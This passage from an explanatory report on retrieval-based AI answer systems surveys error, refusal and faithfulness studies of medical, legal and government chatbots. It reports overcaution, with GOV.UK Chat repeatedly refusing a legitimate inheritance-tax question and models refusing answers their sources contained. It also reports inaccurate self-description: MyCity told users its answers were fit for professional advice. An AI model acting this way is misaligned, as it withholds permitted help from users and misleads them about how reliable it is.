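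The third part of the study comes closest to real use because clinicians rated answers to 100 questions that physicians had actually asked. They again preferred the general models. Two outside experts consulted by JMIR, a medical journal publisher, both found this part the most compelling. OpenEvidence objected that the researchers had a conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company declined.

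A later study reached the opposite conclusion. It used 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, and 149 physicians graded the answers, each within their own specialty. OpenEvidence scored higher than the general models on accuracy, usefulness, quality of sources, verifiability and completeness. *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, by iatroX, a company with its own medical assistant, attributes the disagreement to differences in questions, users, graders and model versions. The choice of questions may have mattered a good deal, since physicians presumably ask OpenEvidence the kinds of questions it has answered well for them before.

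Two of the five qualities in that study, source quality and verifiability, relate to whether sources support a system's statements. But a system can outperform other systems on both and still make unsupported statements, so the result does not show how often it does so.

*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 studies published between 2024 and 2026, found that OpenEvidence avoided fabricated citations. As the legal tools showed, though, a real citation may still not support the sentence it follows. The review also found that OpenEvidence answered best on structured questions covered by a guideline, and that its accuracy varied on complex cases.

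Medical tools may be weakest on complex cases. In a pilot study from November 2025, OpenEvidence was about 34% accurate on difficult subspecialty cases, far below its exam scores. This result is reported secondhand by Vera Health, a competitor, which cautions that the study was small. Even if the figure is right, it does not show how many of the wrong answers were dangerous and how many merely missed a rare diagnosis.

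The NOHARM benchmark (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) measures harm using real consultation cases with more than 4,000 clinical decisions that experts have reviewed. Researchers at Stanford and Harvard released a revised version in July 2026. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's own assistant ranked first, ahead of OpenEvidence and two other products. A hospital choosing between products would find this kind of test more useful than an exam score, but a ranking does not show how often even the best product recommends something harmful. It also doesn't distinguish harmful recommendations that the tool invented from those it copied from an unsuitable source.

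### GOV.UK Chat

The British government has published more about its chatbot's performance than most operators have. The first public figures concern a prototype that the Government Digital Service tested with invited users in late 2023. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), published by the service, reports that the answers were not accurate enough for an official website. Experts who reviewed a sample found "a few cases of hallucination", mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. The prototype ran on GPT-3.5, an already ageing OpenAI model, and retrieved whole web pages, some too long for the model to process. The lead data scientist wrote in reply to a reader that prompt instructions had made the system rely "mainly" on the retrieved pages.

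In two larger pilots that followed, more than 10,000 people tried a web version of GOV.UK Chat, and 641 later tried a version in the GOV.UK app. The web pilot began with invitations to people who used the site to run a business (Government Digital Service, 2024). Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 76% accuracy for the earliest version measured and 90% for the latest.

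The developers made several changes between the two figures. They split pages along their headings, which gave about 700,000 passages by October 2025, and ranked current and relevant types of document higher. They replaced OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. They also had a language model sort questions, so that the system could ask for clarification of ambiguous ones, and had a model check each answer before the user received it. The Government Digital Service credits both its own work and the better models, and the published figures do not separate their effects.

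The remaining 10% includes answers that failed for reasons other than hallucination. Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the failures answered only part of the question. The share of answers containing something unsupported may therefore be well below 10%, but the results include no separate figure for it, although groundedness is one of the team's six criteria. Outsiders cannot work it out either, because the test questions and model answers are not public.

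The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. The announcement does not specify whether the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered. If it does, about 79 of every 100 questions within scope got an accurate answer, 9 got an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 got none. The Government Digital Service reported the same performance in the first weeks after release, when users asked 15,000 questions. At these rates, up to 1,300 of those questions would have got inaccurate or incomplete answers.

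After the chatbot became public, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked it common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) includes a good answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return, and two bad answers. In one of the bad answers, the chatbot said no tax would arise when it was asked whether somebody who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax. Tax may well be due, because the rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value.

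The other bad answer concerned the winter fuel payment, which pensioners must pay back if their income is above £35,000. The tester reported a pension of £33,000, and the chatbot answered "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." The threshold applies to total income, so this answer could be wrong for someone with other income. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold, but a reader might stop after the first sentence. LITRG judged the chatbot's accuracy on tax to be below 90%, based on a sample it describes as much smaller than the government's.

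*The Times* found a similar problem with childcare, according to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*. The newspaper asked what would happen to a parent's tax-free childcare if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. The chatbot replied that the parent would stay eligible because no upper limit affected them at that level. Eligibility ends when expected adjusted net income goes over £100,000, so the conclusion could be correct for this parent. But the answer left out the threshold, and a parent who relied on it might accept a slightly larger raise and lose the benefit.

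The consumer organisation Which? found that the chatbot omitted relevant information even when its sources contained it. Asked about tax on rental income, the chatbot explained the £1,000 tax-free allowance but did not mention the new digital reporting rules for landlords who earn more than £50,000. When the tester asked about those rules directly, it gave the thresholds and dates in detail. It also refused several times to explain how to reduce inheritance tax. On one attempt, it replied that the response had not met the content guidelines, so that refusal came from a check on the finished answer.

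These outside tests used a handful of questions, chosen by people looking for weak points, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they do show the kinds of answers the government's 10% can include. A count of unsupported statements would include the house gift, but it could easily miss the rental answer, because GOV.UK supports everything that answer included.

The chatbot was still running in the app after these tests. The Government Digital Service planned to begin testing ways to add it to the GOV.UK website later in 2026.

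### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City opened a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website in October 2023, using Microsoft's Azure AI service. The city's announcement, quoted in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

In March 2024, reporters from the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY asked the chatbot questions that a small business owner might ask. It replied that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in New York, and so is the third except in rare circumstances.

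Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *New York City's AI chatbot*, that when other people later tried the chatbot, it wrongly suggested an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or for not disclosing a pregnancy. It also said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten if it assessed the damage and informed its customers.

The reports rarely show which pages the chatbot had retrieved, so it is hard to tell which false answers came from the model's training and which from a misread page. The tips answer looks like a misreading. According to Wilkins in *Fight City Hall*, the chatbot repeated real guidance about payroll and then wrongly concluded that "you are allowed to take a portion of your worker's tips". The housing answer contradicted the city's own website, which, according to Quartz, stated that such discrimination had been illegal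 since 2008. It is unclear whether that page was among the 2,000 in the source set.

Answers also varied when the same question was repeated. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord does not make repairs, and got a firm no. The Markup then asked the question twice in identical words, and both replies were very different from the one the lawyer received. The city may have been changing the system at the time. One good answer in a test is therefore weak evidence that the next user will also get a good answer.

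The city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams said the errors were part of introducing new technology, and a Microsoft spokesperson said the company was working with city employees to keep the answers "grounded on the city's official documentation". The city added a more prominent warning not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. The language model evidently either did not receive the warning on the web page or did not follow it.

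Over the next two years, the city improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would accept, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In January 2026, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings, putting its cost at about half a million dollars. A member of his team had read the reporters' coverage and suggested the cut. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February.

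Nobody appears to have published an error rate for MyCity. The reporters documented false answers to basic questions but did not report how many questions they had asked. Readers also sent in the answers that shocked them.

### Error rates and what they count

The table gives the error rates from these tests. In the rows for medical tools and GOV.UK Chat, an error is a wrong or incomplete answer, whether or not it contains an unsupported statement. A dash means no figure is known.

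| System and date | Source set | Unit counted | Error rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM, July 2025 | 10 to 300 documents on TikTok | Answers with at least one hallucination | 13% (2 of 15) | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, July 2025 | The same | The same | 40% (6 of 15) | – |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5), August 2025 | 10 or 100 of the same documents | The same | 40% (4 of 10) | – |
| OpenEvidence, published June 2026 | Medical literature | Exam questions not answered correctly | 10.4% (52 of 500) | – |
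| UpToDate Expert AI, published June 2026 | UpToDate's reference articles | The same | 11.6% (58 of 500) | – |
| OpenEvidence, pilot study, November 2025 | Medical literature | Complex cases not answered correctly | About 66% | – |
| GOV.UK Chat, published March 2026 | 80,000 to 100,000 GOV.UK pages | Answers that fell short of any standard for published content | 10% | 12% of questions within its scope |
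| MyCity chatbot, March and April 2024 | More than 2,000 city web pages | Individual false answers, with no total | – | – |

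## Why do errors survive when the right documents are available?

A company can have the right document in its source set and still give employees wrong answers. The search has to find the right passage, the passage has to contain every condition that matters, the system has to choose it over competing passages, and the model has to report it accurately. If each requirement were met 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 81% of answers would be right.

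### Finding the whole answer

People describe their problems in everyday words, while the documents that answer them often use official ones. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, measured how often this mismatch makes searches fail. They collected 1,039 legal questions that Korean citizens had sent to the government as civil complaints in 2023, along with the officials' replies. They searched 41,389 passages of Korean law for the provisions the officials had cited. For 52% to 56% of the questions, none of those provisions appeared in the first 200 results. Vector search, keyword search and a combination of the two did about equally badly. Kim and Lee had excluded questions that named a law, so finding the right provisions was probably harder than it would be for a lawyer's questions.

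A search can also return the wrong document because its wording is similar to the question, as when the old memo on leave ranks above the handbook. Some answers need two passages, only one of which resembles the question. For example, the handbook may grant leave to "eligible employees" and define that term forty pages later. The definition may never mention leave, so a single search will probably miss it. Mishra and colleagues point out that the model in a system that searches only once cannot pause to retrieve the missing text.

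A model can also omit conditions after a successful search. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) sorted an assistant's errors by cause. In 19 of 100 cases, the search had missed the relevant passage. In others, the search had worked well enough, but the model used only part of the retrieved text and left out a caveat or a condition. An assistant could therefore tell a new recruit that they get 16 weeks even if the passage it received required a year's service.

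### Documents that disagree

A search can return a document that is out of date or does not apply to the person asking, as the legal tools' errors showed. If the model receives the memo but not the handbook, nothing in the prompt shows that the 12-week figure is out of date.

If both documents reach the model, it should at least mention that they disagree. *ConflictScore* (2026) tested this by having GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B write short reports on 100 questions, using retrieved web pages that contradicted each other. Stronger instructions to give a balanced account sometimes worked no better than simpler ones, and the improvements were small. The paper calls these results suggestive, but they give operators little reason to expect a prompt instruction to solve the problem.

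Studies reviewed by Jeripity Venkata found that models tend to rely on whichever passage agrees with what they learned in training. In the leave example, this could lead a model to use the memo instead of the handbook. US federal law entitles many employees to 12 weeks of unpaid family leave, a figure that will have appeared often in a model's training data, whereas the company's 16 weeks appears only in the handbook.

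### Passages that contradict trained-in knowledge

To find out whether a model follows a document or its training, researchers make the two disagree. They first ask a question without any document and record the answer. Then they change one fact in a passage, ask again with the edited passage in the prompt, and check whether the model repeats its first answer or gives the edited fact. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a passage about a fictional institute, changing the place it was founded from Northbridge to Southbridge.

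RAG-Stress, which appeared in October 2026, tested 15 systems on three sets of general-knowledge questions and on medical exam questions in English and Chinese. It scores each system only on questions that it answered correctly without documents:

misleading rate = questions on which the system switches to the false answer / questions it answered correctly without documents

An answer that mentions both versions does not count as a switch. Each system was tested separately under a strict and a permissive instruction. The strict instruction told the system to treat the documents as the "primary source of truth", even if they appeared mistaken. The permissive one told it to prefer its own knowledge if the documents conflicted with well-known facts. The table shows how often the systems were misled on one of the general-knowledge sets, averaged over three positions of the false statement within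 the passage.

| System | Strict instruction | Permissive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 10.4% |
| Average of seven large models, including these three | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Average of four small open models | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Average of four models trained as search agents | 48.0% | 37.6% |

The large models did about as badly on the English medical questions, with averages of 24.0% and 11.1%. Under the strict instruction, the 15 systems adopted the false answer more often when it came at the end of the passage (37.0%) than at the beginning (31.4%) or in the middle (30.3%). People checked 1,000 of the edited passages and found that 88.1% were fluent, supported the false answer and met the other requirements, so faulty edits explain little of the result.

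A low misleading rate can be a problem for the operator of a restricted system, who wants the model to report what the document states. The large models did so only about a fifth of the time under the strict instruction. However, that instruction did not forbid using other knowledge, and other passages in the prompt may have supported the true answer. In a separate check with 500 questions, Zhou and colleagues made sure that no other passage contained the true or the false answer. Llama-3-8B gave the false answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 38.3% in the main test. The check also used different questions and a compressed version of the model, so the change in passages may account for only part of the increase.

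These rates are far below the near-100% that Jeripity Venkata found when a model received one false sentence and an instruction to rely only on the document. Earlier experiments differed almost as much. In one, models kept their trained-in answer about 47% of the time, while in another they followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes this gap to how the researchers wrote the false passages. If they only swap a name, the rest of the passage may still fit the original name and reveal the change, which doesn't happen when they write the whole passage around the false answer.

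The plausibility of the false statement also matters. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) give the example of a model that attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder. A plausible contradicting passage blames the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one blames a dance party. When told to use only the passage, all six models in the study did worse if it contradicted what they had learned. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, with accuracy about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on passages that agreed with what it had learned. Conflict had little effect when the task was only to copy out a sentence, which favours systems that quote. A system answering from a company handbook is therefore most likely to get unusual policies wrong, such as a full year of paid leave.

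### Do stronger models follow documents more closely?

Test results conflict on whether stronger models are less likely to adopt false statements. In RAG-Stress, the large models adopted them less often than the small ones. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment with a single false sentence, however, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always followed the sentence, while the open model Llama 4 Maverick did so about 85% of the time. GPT-5.2's large drop suggests that a strong model can also stick to its own answers.

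Stronger models seem to respond more to instructions about which source to trust. In RAG-Stress, allowing models to use their own knowledge cut the misleading rate by more than half for large models, a third for small models and about a fifth for search agents. When Jeripity Venkata told models to ignore the document, the three commercial models still followed it at most 12% of the time, while the two open models followed it more than half the time. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform, so an operator who chooses a strong model needs to test it with the exact instructions and the kind of documents it will receive.

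### When the document is wrong

In May 2024, Google's AI search advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, note that both answers were faithful to the retrieved pages, which were a forum joke and a satirical article. A grader who checked only whether the pages supported the answers would have passed both. A model that relied more on its training would probably have done better.

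The argument for following documents anyway is strongest when the model has no better information. Public training text doesn't include a private company's leave policy, for example. Readers can also check an answer that follows the company's handbook, but they have no source for checking one that silently corrects it. If the handbook contains a misprint, correcting it once fixes the answer for every employee.

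However, a stricter instruction can do harm without a matching benefit. In the 500-question check, it made two small models adopt false answers more often, by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points. On questions the models had got wrong without documents, correct documents helped about equally under both instructions. The models already used documents when they would otherwise have answered wrongly, so the stricter instruction mainly made them abandon correct answers.

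Pham and Tran measured this trade-off with GRACE, a test that asks the same question with different sets of facts from Wikidata, a public database. The facts may be correct, lack the crucial link, contain a false link, or contain both the true and the false one. A system's score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and refusals count as zero. If a share π of the documents is right, a method with a fixed rule scores

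score = π × (score with right documents) + (1 − π) × (score with wrong documents)

With the language model Qwen3.5, methods that follow the documents scored between 64 and 72 when the documents were right and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. Astute RAG, which starts from the model's own knowledge, scored 40 and −8 in the same two cases. The comparison below uses 68 and −65 as typical scores for a method that follows the documents.

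| Share of right documents | Follows documents | Starts from own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 65 | 39 |
| 67% | 24 | 24 |
| 50% | 2 | 16 |

Following the documents is better whenever more than about two-thirds of them are right. A well-kept handbook should easily exceed that, but a collection of random web pages may not. The figures come from questions about public facts, about half of which the model could answer on its own. The case for following the document is stronger for questions about a private policy.

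Pham and Tran also built a system that produces both the document's answer and the model's own, then uses the operator's estimate of π to choose between them. With the correct estimate, it beat the best existing method by up to 26 points and never did significantly worse. Its advantage disappeared when the model did not know the answer. An operator may also have no good estimate of π.

A disagreement between document and model cannot replace that estimate, because it shows that one of them is wrong but not which. The AdaCAD method, for example, gives the document more weight the more the two disagree. Pham and Tran tested it on 267 cases in which the document was wrong and Llama 3.1 had learned the right answer. With AdaCAD, the model answered wrongly in 69.7% of them. Without it, the model answered wrongly in 19.9% and mostly declined to answer.

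A restricted system could still use such disagreements as a warning. If a figure in the handbook seems odd given the model's training, the operator might want someone to check the page, while the employee still gets the handbook's answer.

### Misread passages and added details

A model can misreport the right passage even when it has no reason to doubt it. It may fail to attribute a statement to its speaker, as when NotebookLM and the other assistants in the TikTok study presented a senator's opinion as fact. It may also treat missing information as a negative answer. In an example from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), a system was asked how much a company called Green Fields raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but not fundraising, and the system answered that the company had raised nothing when it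 should have declined to answer.

The same paper describes a request to summarise a patient's medical history from hospital records. The system replied that the patient had Parkinson's disease with tremors, slow movement and poor balance. The paper classifies this reply as containing fabricated content. Like "on full pay", the symptoms are an addition that a model can easily produce from training, whatever the patient's file contains, because they are typical of the disease.

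### How much of the error comes from retrieval?

Researchers can estimate how much each part of a system contributes by replacing one part at a time. In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) built six systems by pairing each of three embedding models with each of two language models. They wrote 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and gave every system the same 4,876 passages from a guide for judges. In the table, "unsupported" means that the retrieved passages do not support the answer, even if it is correct.

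| Embedding model | Right passage retrieved | Correct answers: Gemini 3.1 Pro / GPT-5.2 | Unsupported answers: Gemini 3.1 Pro / GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% / 93% | 5% / 3% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% / 76% | 4% / 13% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% / 73% | 8% / 18% |

Some errors that appear to arise when the model writes its answer begin in retrieval. Replacing the embedding model changed the share of correct answers by up to 20 percentage points, while replacing the language model changed it by one or two. Worse retrieval also led GPT-5.2 to give more unsupported answers, from 3 with the best retrieval to 13 or 18 with the others.

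Butler and Butler founded the company that makes Kanon 2 Embedder, the model that did best in their comparison. They also worded the questions to be as unlike the relevant passages as possible, so retrieval matters more than it would if the questions repeated the documents' terms. An embedding model that works well on one collection may not work well on another. OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Large did best in an earlier comparison on legal texts, in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025), but found the right passage for barely half of Butler and Butler's questions.

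Kim and Lee's study of the Korean complaints tested 12 configurations, combining three search methods, two rerankers and two language models, GPT-4o and the Korean model EXAONE-3.5. An answer counted as correct only if it reached the same conclusion as the official's reply for the same reasons. All 12 configurations got between 11% and 14% right, compared with about 10% for the two models without documents. Retrieval had a larger effect on clear errors, which fell from 48.5% to between 41% and 43% for GPT-4o and from 58.6% to between 24% and 28% for EXAONE. The judge gave inconsistent verdicts on most of EXAONE's other answers, so they may not have been much better.

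GPT-4o tended to do better when the reranker put the relevant laws near the top. In one configuration, raising the ranking-quality score from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 5.2. But the average score was only 0.23, and by the same formula, a more realistic gain of 0.1 would raise the odds by about 18%.

Kim and Lee also conclude that finding more of the relevant laws in the first 200 results can make answers worse, because too much text overwhelms the model. Their data provide little support for this. The model always received 20 passages, so finding more of the relevant laws did not lengthen its prompt, and the effect on correct answers was statistically significant in only 2 of the 12 configurations.

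They then used GPT-4o to classify the cause of each wrong answer. It attributed about 72% of the causes in its own wrong answers to misinterpreting the law and 27% to retrieval. This seems to contradict Butler and Butler, but 27% is probably too low, since the search had missed every cited law for more than half of the questions. GPT-4o was given only the question and the two replies when classifying errors, not the retrieved passages, so it could not distinguish a law the model had misread from one it had never received.

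The balance between retrieval and writing errors therefore depends on the system and the questions. Better search is likely to help most when people's wording differs greatly from that of the documents. The Westlaw tool made reasoning errors on one question in five, so it needed more accurate reading of the documents it retrieved at least as much as better search.

The same method works for the leave question. Suppose the search passes only its top result to the model, and an operator tries several changes, each to the original system.

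| Change to the system | What the model receives | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | The memo | "12 weeks" |
| A stronger language model | The memo | "12 weeks" |
| A stricter instruction to use only the documents | The memo | "12 weeks" |
| Five passages instead of one | The memo and the handbook | "12 weeks", "16 weeks" or both |
| A filter that excludes documents from before 2025 | The handbook | "16 weeks" |
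| The same filter, but with a split that cuts off the year's service condition | Part of the handbook | "16 weeks", even for a new recruit |

The stronger model and the stricter instruction do not prevent the error, because the fault occurs before the model starts writing. The date filter works if the memo carries its true date. Deleting the memo works regardless of its date, but someone first has to notice that it is still among the sources.

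## When should the system decline to answer?

If an employee asks "Is my leave fully paid?" and the documents do not specify this, the best reply is to say so. The search will still return the handbook page on leave, because a vector search always returns its closest matches, even if none contains the answer. The system then has to detect that the page is about leave but does not answer the question.

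### Relevant passages can lack the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency separately from relevance. A question Q has sufficient context in a set of passages C if and only if there is an answer A′ that is plausible given the information in C. This test doesn't require knowing the true answer, so a program can run it while the user waits.

By this definition, the old memo is sufficient context for "How much leave do I get?", even though the 12 weeks it gives is out of date. If the search returns both the memo and the handbook, the context is insufficient unless the passages show which one is in force.

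Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give an example of a relevant but insufficient passage. The question is which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. The passage explains what a 404 error is and lists common causes, but never mentions a laboratory.

Passages that are relevant but don't contain the answer are harder to detect than irrelevant ones. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested a crude check that counts how many of the question's words appear in the passage. The check ranked the answerable question above the unanswerable one 99.3% of the time when the unanswerable question was about something else, but only 57.3% of the time when people had written it about the same passage. Guessing would get 50%. A relevant passage also gives the model something plausible to cite, even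 if it doesn't answer the question.

### Wrong answers with insufficient passages

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult cases, each a question with some passages, by whether the passages were sufficient to answer the question. They were sufficient in 63 cases and insufficient in 52. To label larger collections, the researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. The table shows how three models from 2024 answered the human-labelled cases.

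| Model | Sufficient passages: correct / refused / wrong | Insufficient passages: correct / refused / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |

When the passages were insufficient, the models usually declined to answer, but Gemini and Claude still gave wrong answers more than a third of the time. On larger question sets, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite such passages, partly by guessing between two options and partly by using knowledge from training. Joren and colleagues count these correct answers as successes, but the operator of a restricted system should not, because the sources do not support them.

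According to Rashtchian and Juan, the small model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no passages and 66.1% wrongly when given insufficient ones. The first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those for which the search found too little. If those questions are harder, the comparison overstates the effect of the insufficient passages.

Other results from the study are mixed. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without passages and 18.6% with them, but GPT-4o's rate fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some fall is desirable, since retrieval is meant to make more questions answerable. For Mistral, another small model, retrieval reduced wrong answers on one question set from 63.6% to 59.4%. The evidence that passages make models overconfident is therefore weaker than the Gemma figures suggest, though there is much stronger evidence that models often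 answer from insufficient passages.

### Tests from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the full study on the leading models of 2026, but three tests published that year cover parts of it. Chen and colleagues told 12 small open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of such questions.

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 larger models, mostly from 2025, on 227 business questions whose retrieved documents were on topic but insufficient to answer them. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, declining 42.7% of the questions, while one of the Qwen models declined only 6.6%. Explicit prompt rules about missing or conflicting information made a statistically significant difference to refusals for only 2 of the 13 models. The same rules helped every model point out contradictions between documents, because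 contradictions are visible in the text. To notice missing information, a model has to work out what the answer would require.

These refusal rates are far below the 81% to 100% in HALC-Bench, where models had to recognise that a figure was missing from a long text. Some of the models in HALC-Bench were newer. A missing figure is probably easier to notice than a gap in the documents supplied for an open-ended business question, which a model can partly answer. The business prompts also contained many other requirements, such as formatting rules, that may have distracted the models.

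The third test compares models with and without search, using questions that nobody can properly answer, such as those that have a false premise or leave out necessary details. In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked ten models 889 such questions without telling them that they could decline. A refusal counted as correct only if it gave the right reason.

| Model | Correct refusals: without / with search | Wrong answers: without / with search | Ran out of searches |
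|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% / 25.2% | 68.8% / 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% / 26.8% | 47.4% / 46.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% / 42.9% | 52.9% / 50.6% | 4.6% |

Search reduced correct refusals for nine of the ten models, but it did not always lead to more wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5 often used up its eight searches without giving any reply. The models searched a general copy of Wikipedia, so the test does not measure how often a system restricted to specified sources would fail.

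### What a wrong answer costs

A system that never declines will make mistakes, and one that always declines is useless. Two measures describe the balance:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

error among answered questions = wrong answers / questions answered

The right balance depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If the system's answer has a probability p of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p)c on average. This is more than 0, the value of refusing, when

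p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%. The threshold is 50% when the harm and good are equal, and 90% when the harm is nine times as great. In a restricted system, "right" should mean both correct and supported by the sources, so what the model learned in training about other employers' leave policies should not raise that chance.

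A refusal may also deserve a penalty, for example if the employee then has to phone the personnel department. If the penalty is r points, the threshold falls to (c − r) / (1 + c). With c at 4 and r at 1, the system should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 60%.

In most tests of language models, c is 0, so even a wild guess scores at least as well as a refusal. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that this encourages developers to build models that guess, and they propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions.

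An invented example with 100 questions shows why an error rate needs the coverage next to it.

| System | Answered | Wrong answers, of all 100 | Error among answered questions | Points if c = 1 | Points if c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100 | 20 | 20% | 60 | 0 |
| Declines the 40 questions it is least sure of | 60 | 5 | 8% | 50 | 35 |
| Declines 75 questions at random | 25 | 5 | 20% | 15 | 0 |

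Vendors could advertise a 5% error rate for both the second and third systems, but an answer from the third is no more reliable than one from the system that answers everything. Ask Practical Law AI similarly kept its headline error rate down by leaving most questions without a complete answer. The table also shows that careful refusal does not always help, since the system that answers everything scores best when c is 1.

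### Estimating the chance of being right

The threshold is useful only if the system can estimate p, and a model's own estimate is often poor. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had models rate their confidence in their responses. The models gave the maximum rating more than 73% of the time, although only 40% to 69% of their responses were right. A system with a threshold of 80% would still give almost all of those responses.

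Joren and colleagues predicted wrong answers by combining the model's stated confidence with whether a smaller model classified the passages as sufficient. They fitted a logistic regression to these two signals, and the system declined to answer when the predicted risk was too high. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised accuracy among answered questions by over 10% for Gemma at low coverage on one question set, and by over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. On another set, it gave Gemma no benefit.

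A simpler rule would be to decline whenever the passages are insufficient. Joren and colleagues reject it because it would block correct answers based on the model's training. That objection mostly does not apply to a restricted system, which is not supposed to give those answers. But the best checker in the study classified about 6.5% of the sufficient cases as insufficient, so the system would wrongly decline those questions. The rule also would not prevent all wrong answers, since Gemini had a 14.3% error rate even with sufficient passages.

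A sufficiency check can also be fast enough to run on every question. RINSE, built by Chen and colleagues, takes 36.5 milliseconds per question. It checks whether the passages cover every part of the question and whether any of them offers an answer, then adds a small language model's assessment of all the passages together. RINSE ranked the sufficient version of a case above the insufficient version 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model asked directly. These figures are lower than the 93% for Gemini 1.5 Pro because the measures differ and because Chen and colleagues designed their cases to remove easy clues. On the hardest question set, RINSE scored only 68.4%.

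When a check finds a gap, the system can search again before it declines. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that keeps searching for sufficient context before it answers.

Training a model to decline has had mixed results. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers. On one question set, the trained model declined 2.2% of the time, down from 11.8%, and gave more wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a newer method that trains a model to decline according to a confidence threshold set in the prompt. An operator could then set a high threshold for questions about pay and a lower one for questions about the canteen.

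### When the answer was there all along

The opposite fault is a false refusal, in which the system replies that the sources do not contain the answer when they do. This can do as much harm as a wrong answer. An employee told that the documents do not mention parental leave may conclude that the company offers none. A refusal usually has no citation to check, so the employee would have to search the handbook to discover the mistake.

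Chen and colleagues measured both faults in the same models, using 300 questions whose passages were sufficient to answer them and 300 whose passages were not. The table shows results for five of the twelve models.

| Model | Answered despite insufficient passages | Refused despite sufficient passages |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% |
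| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |

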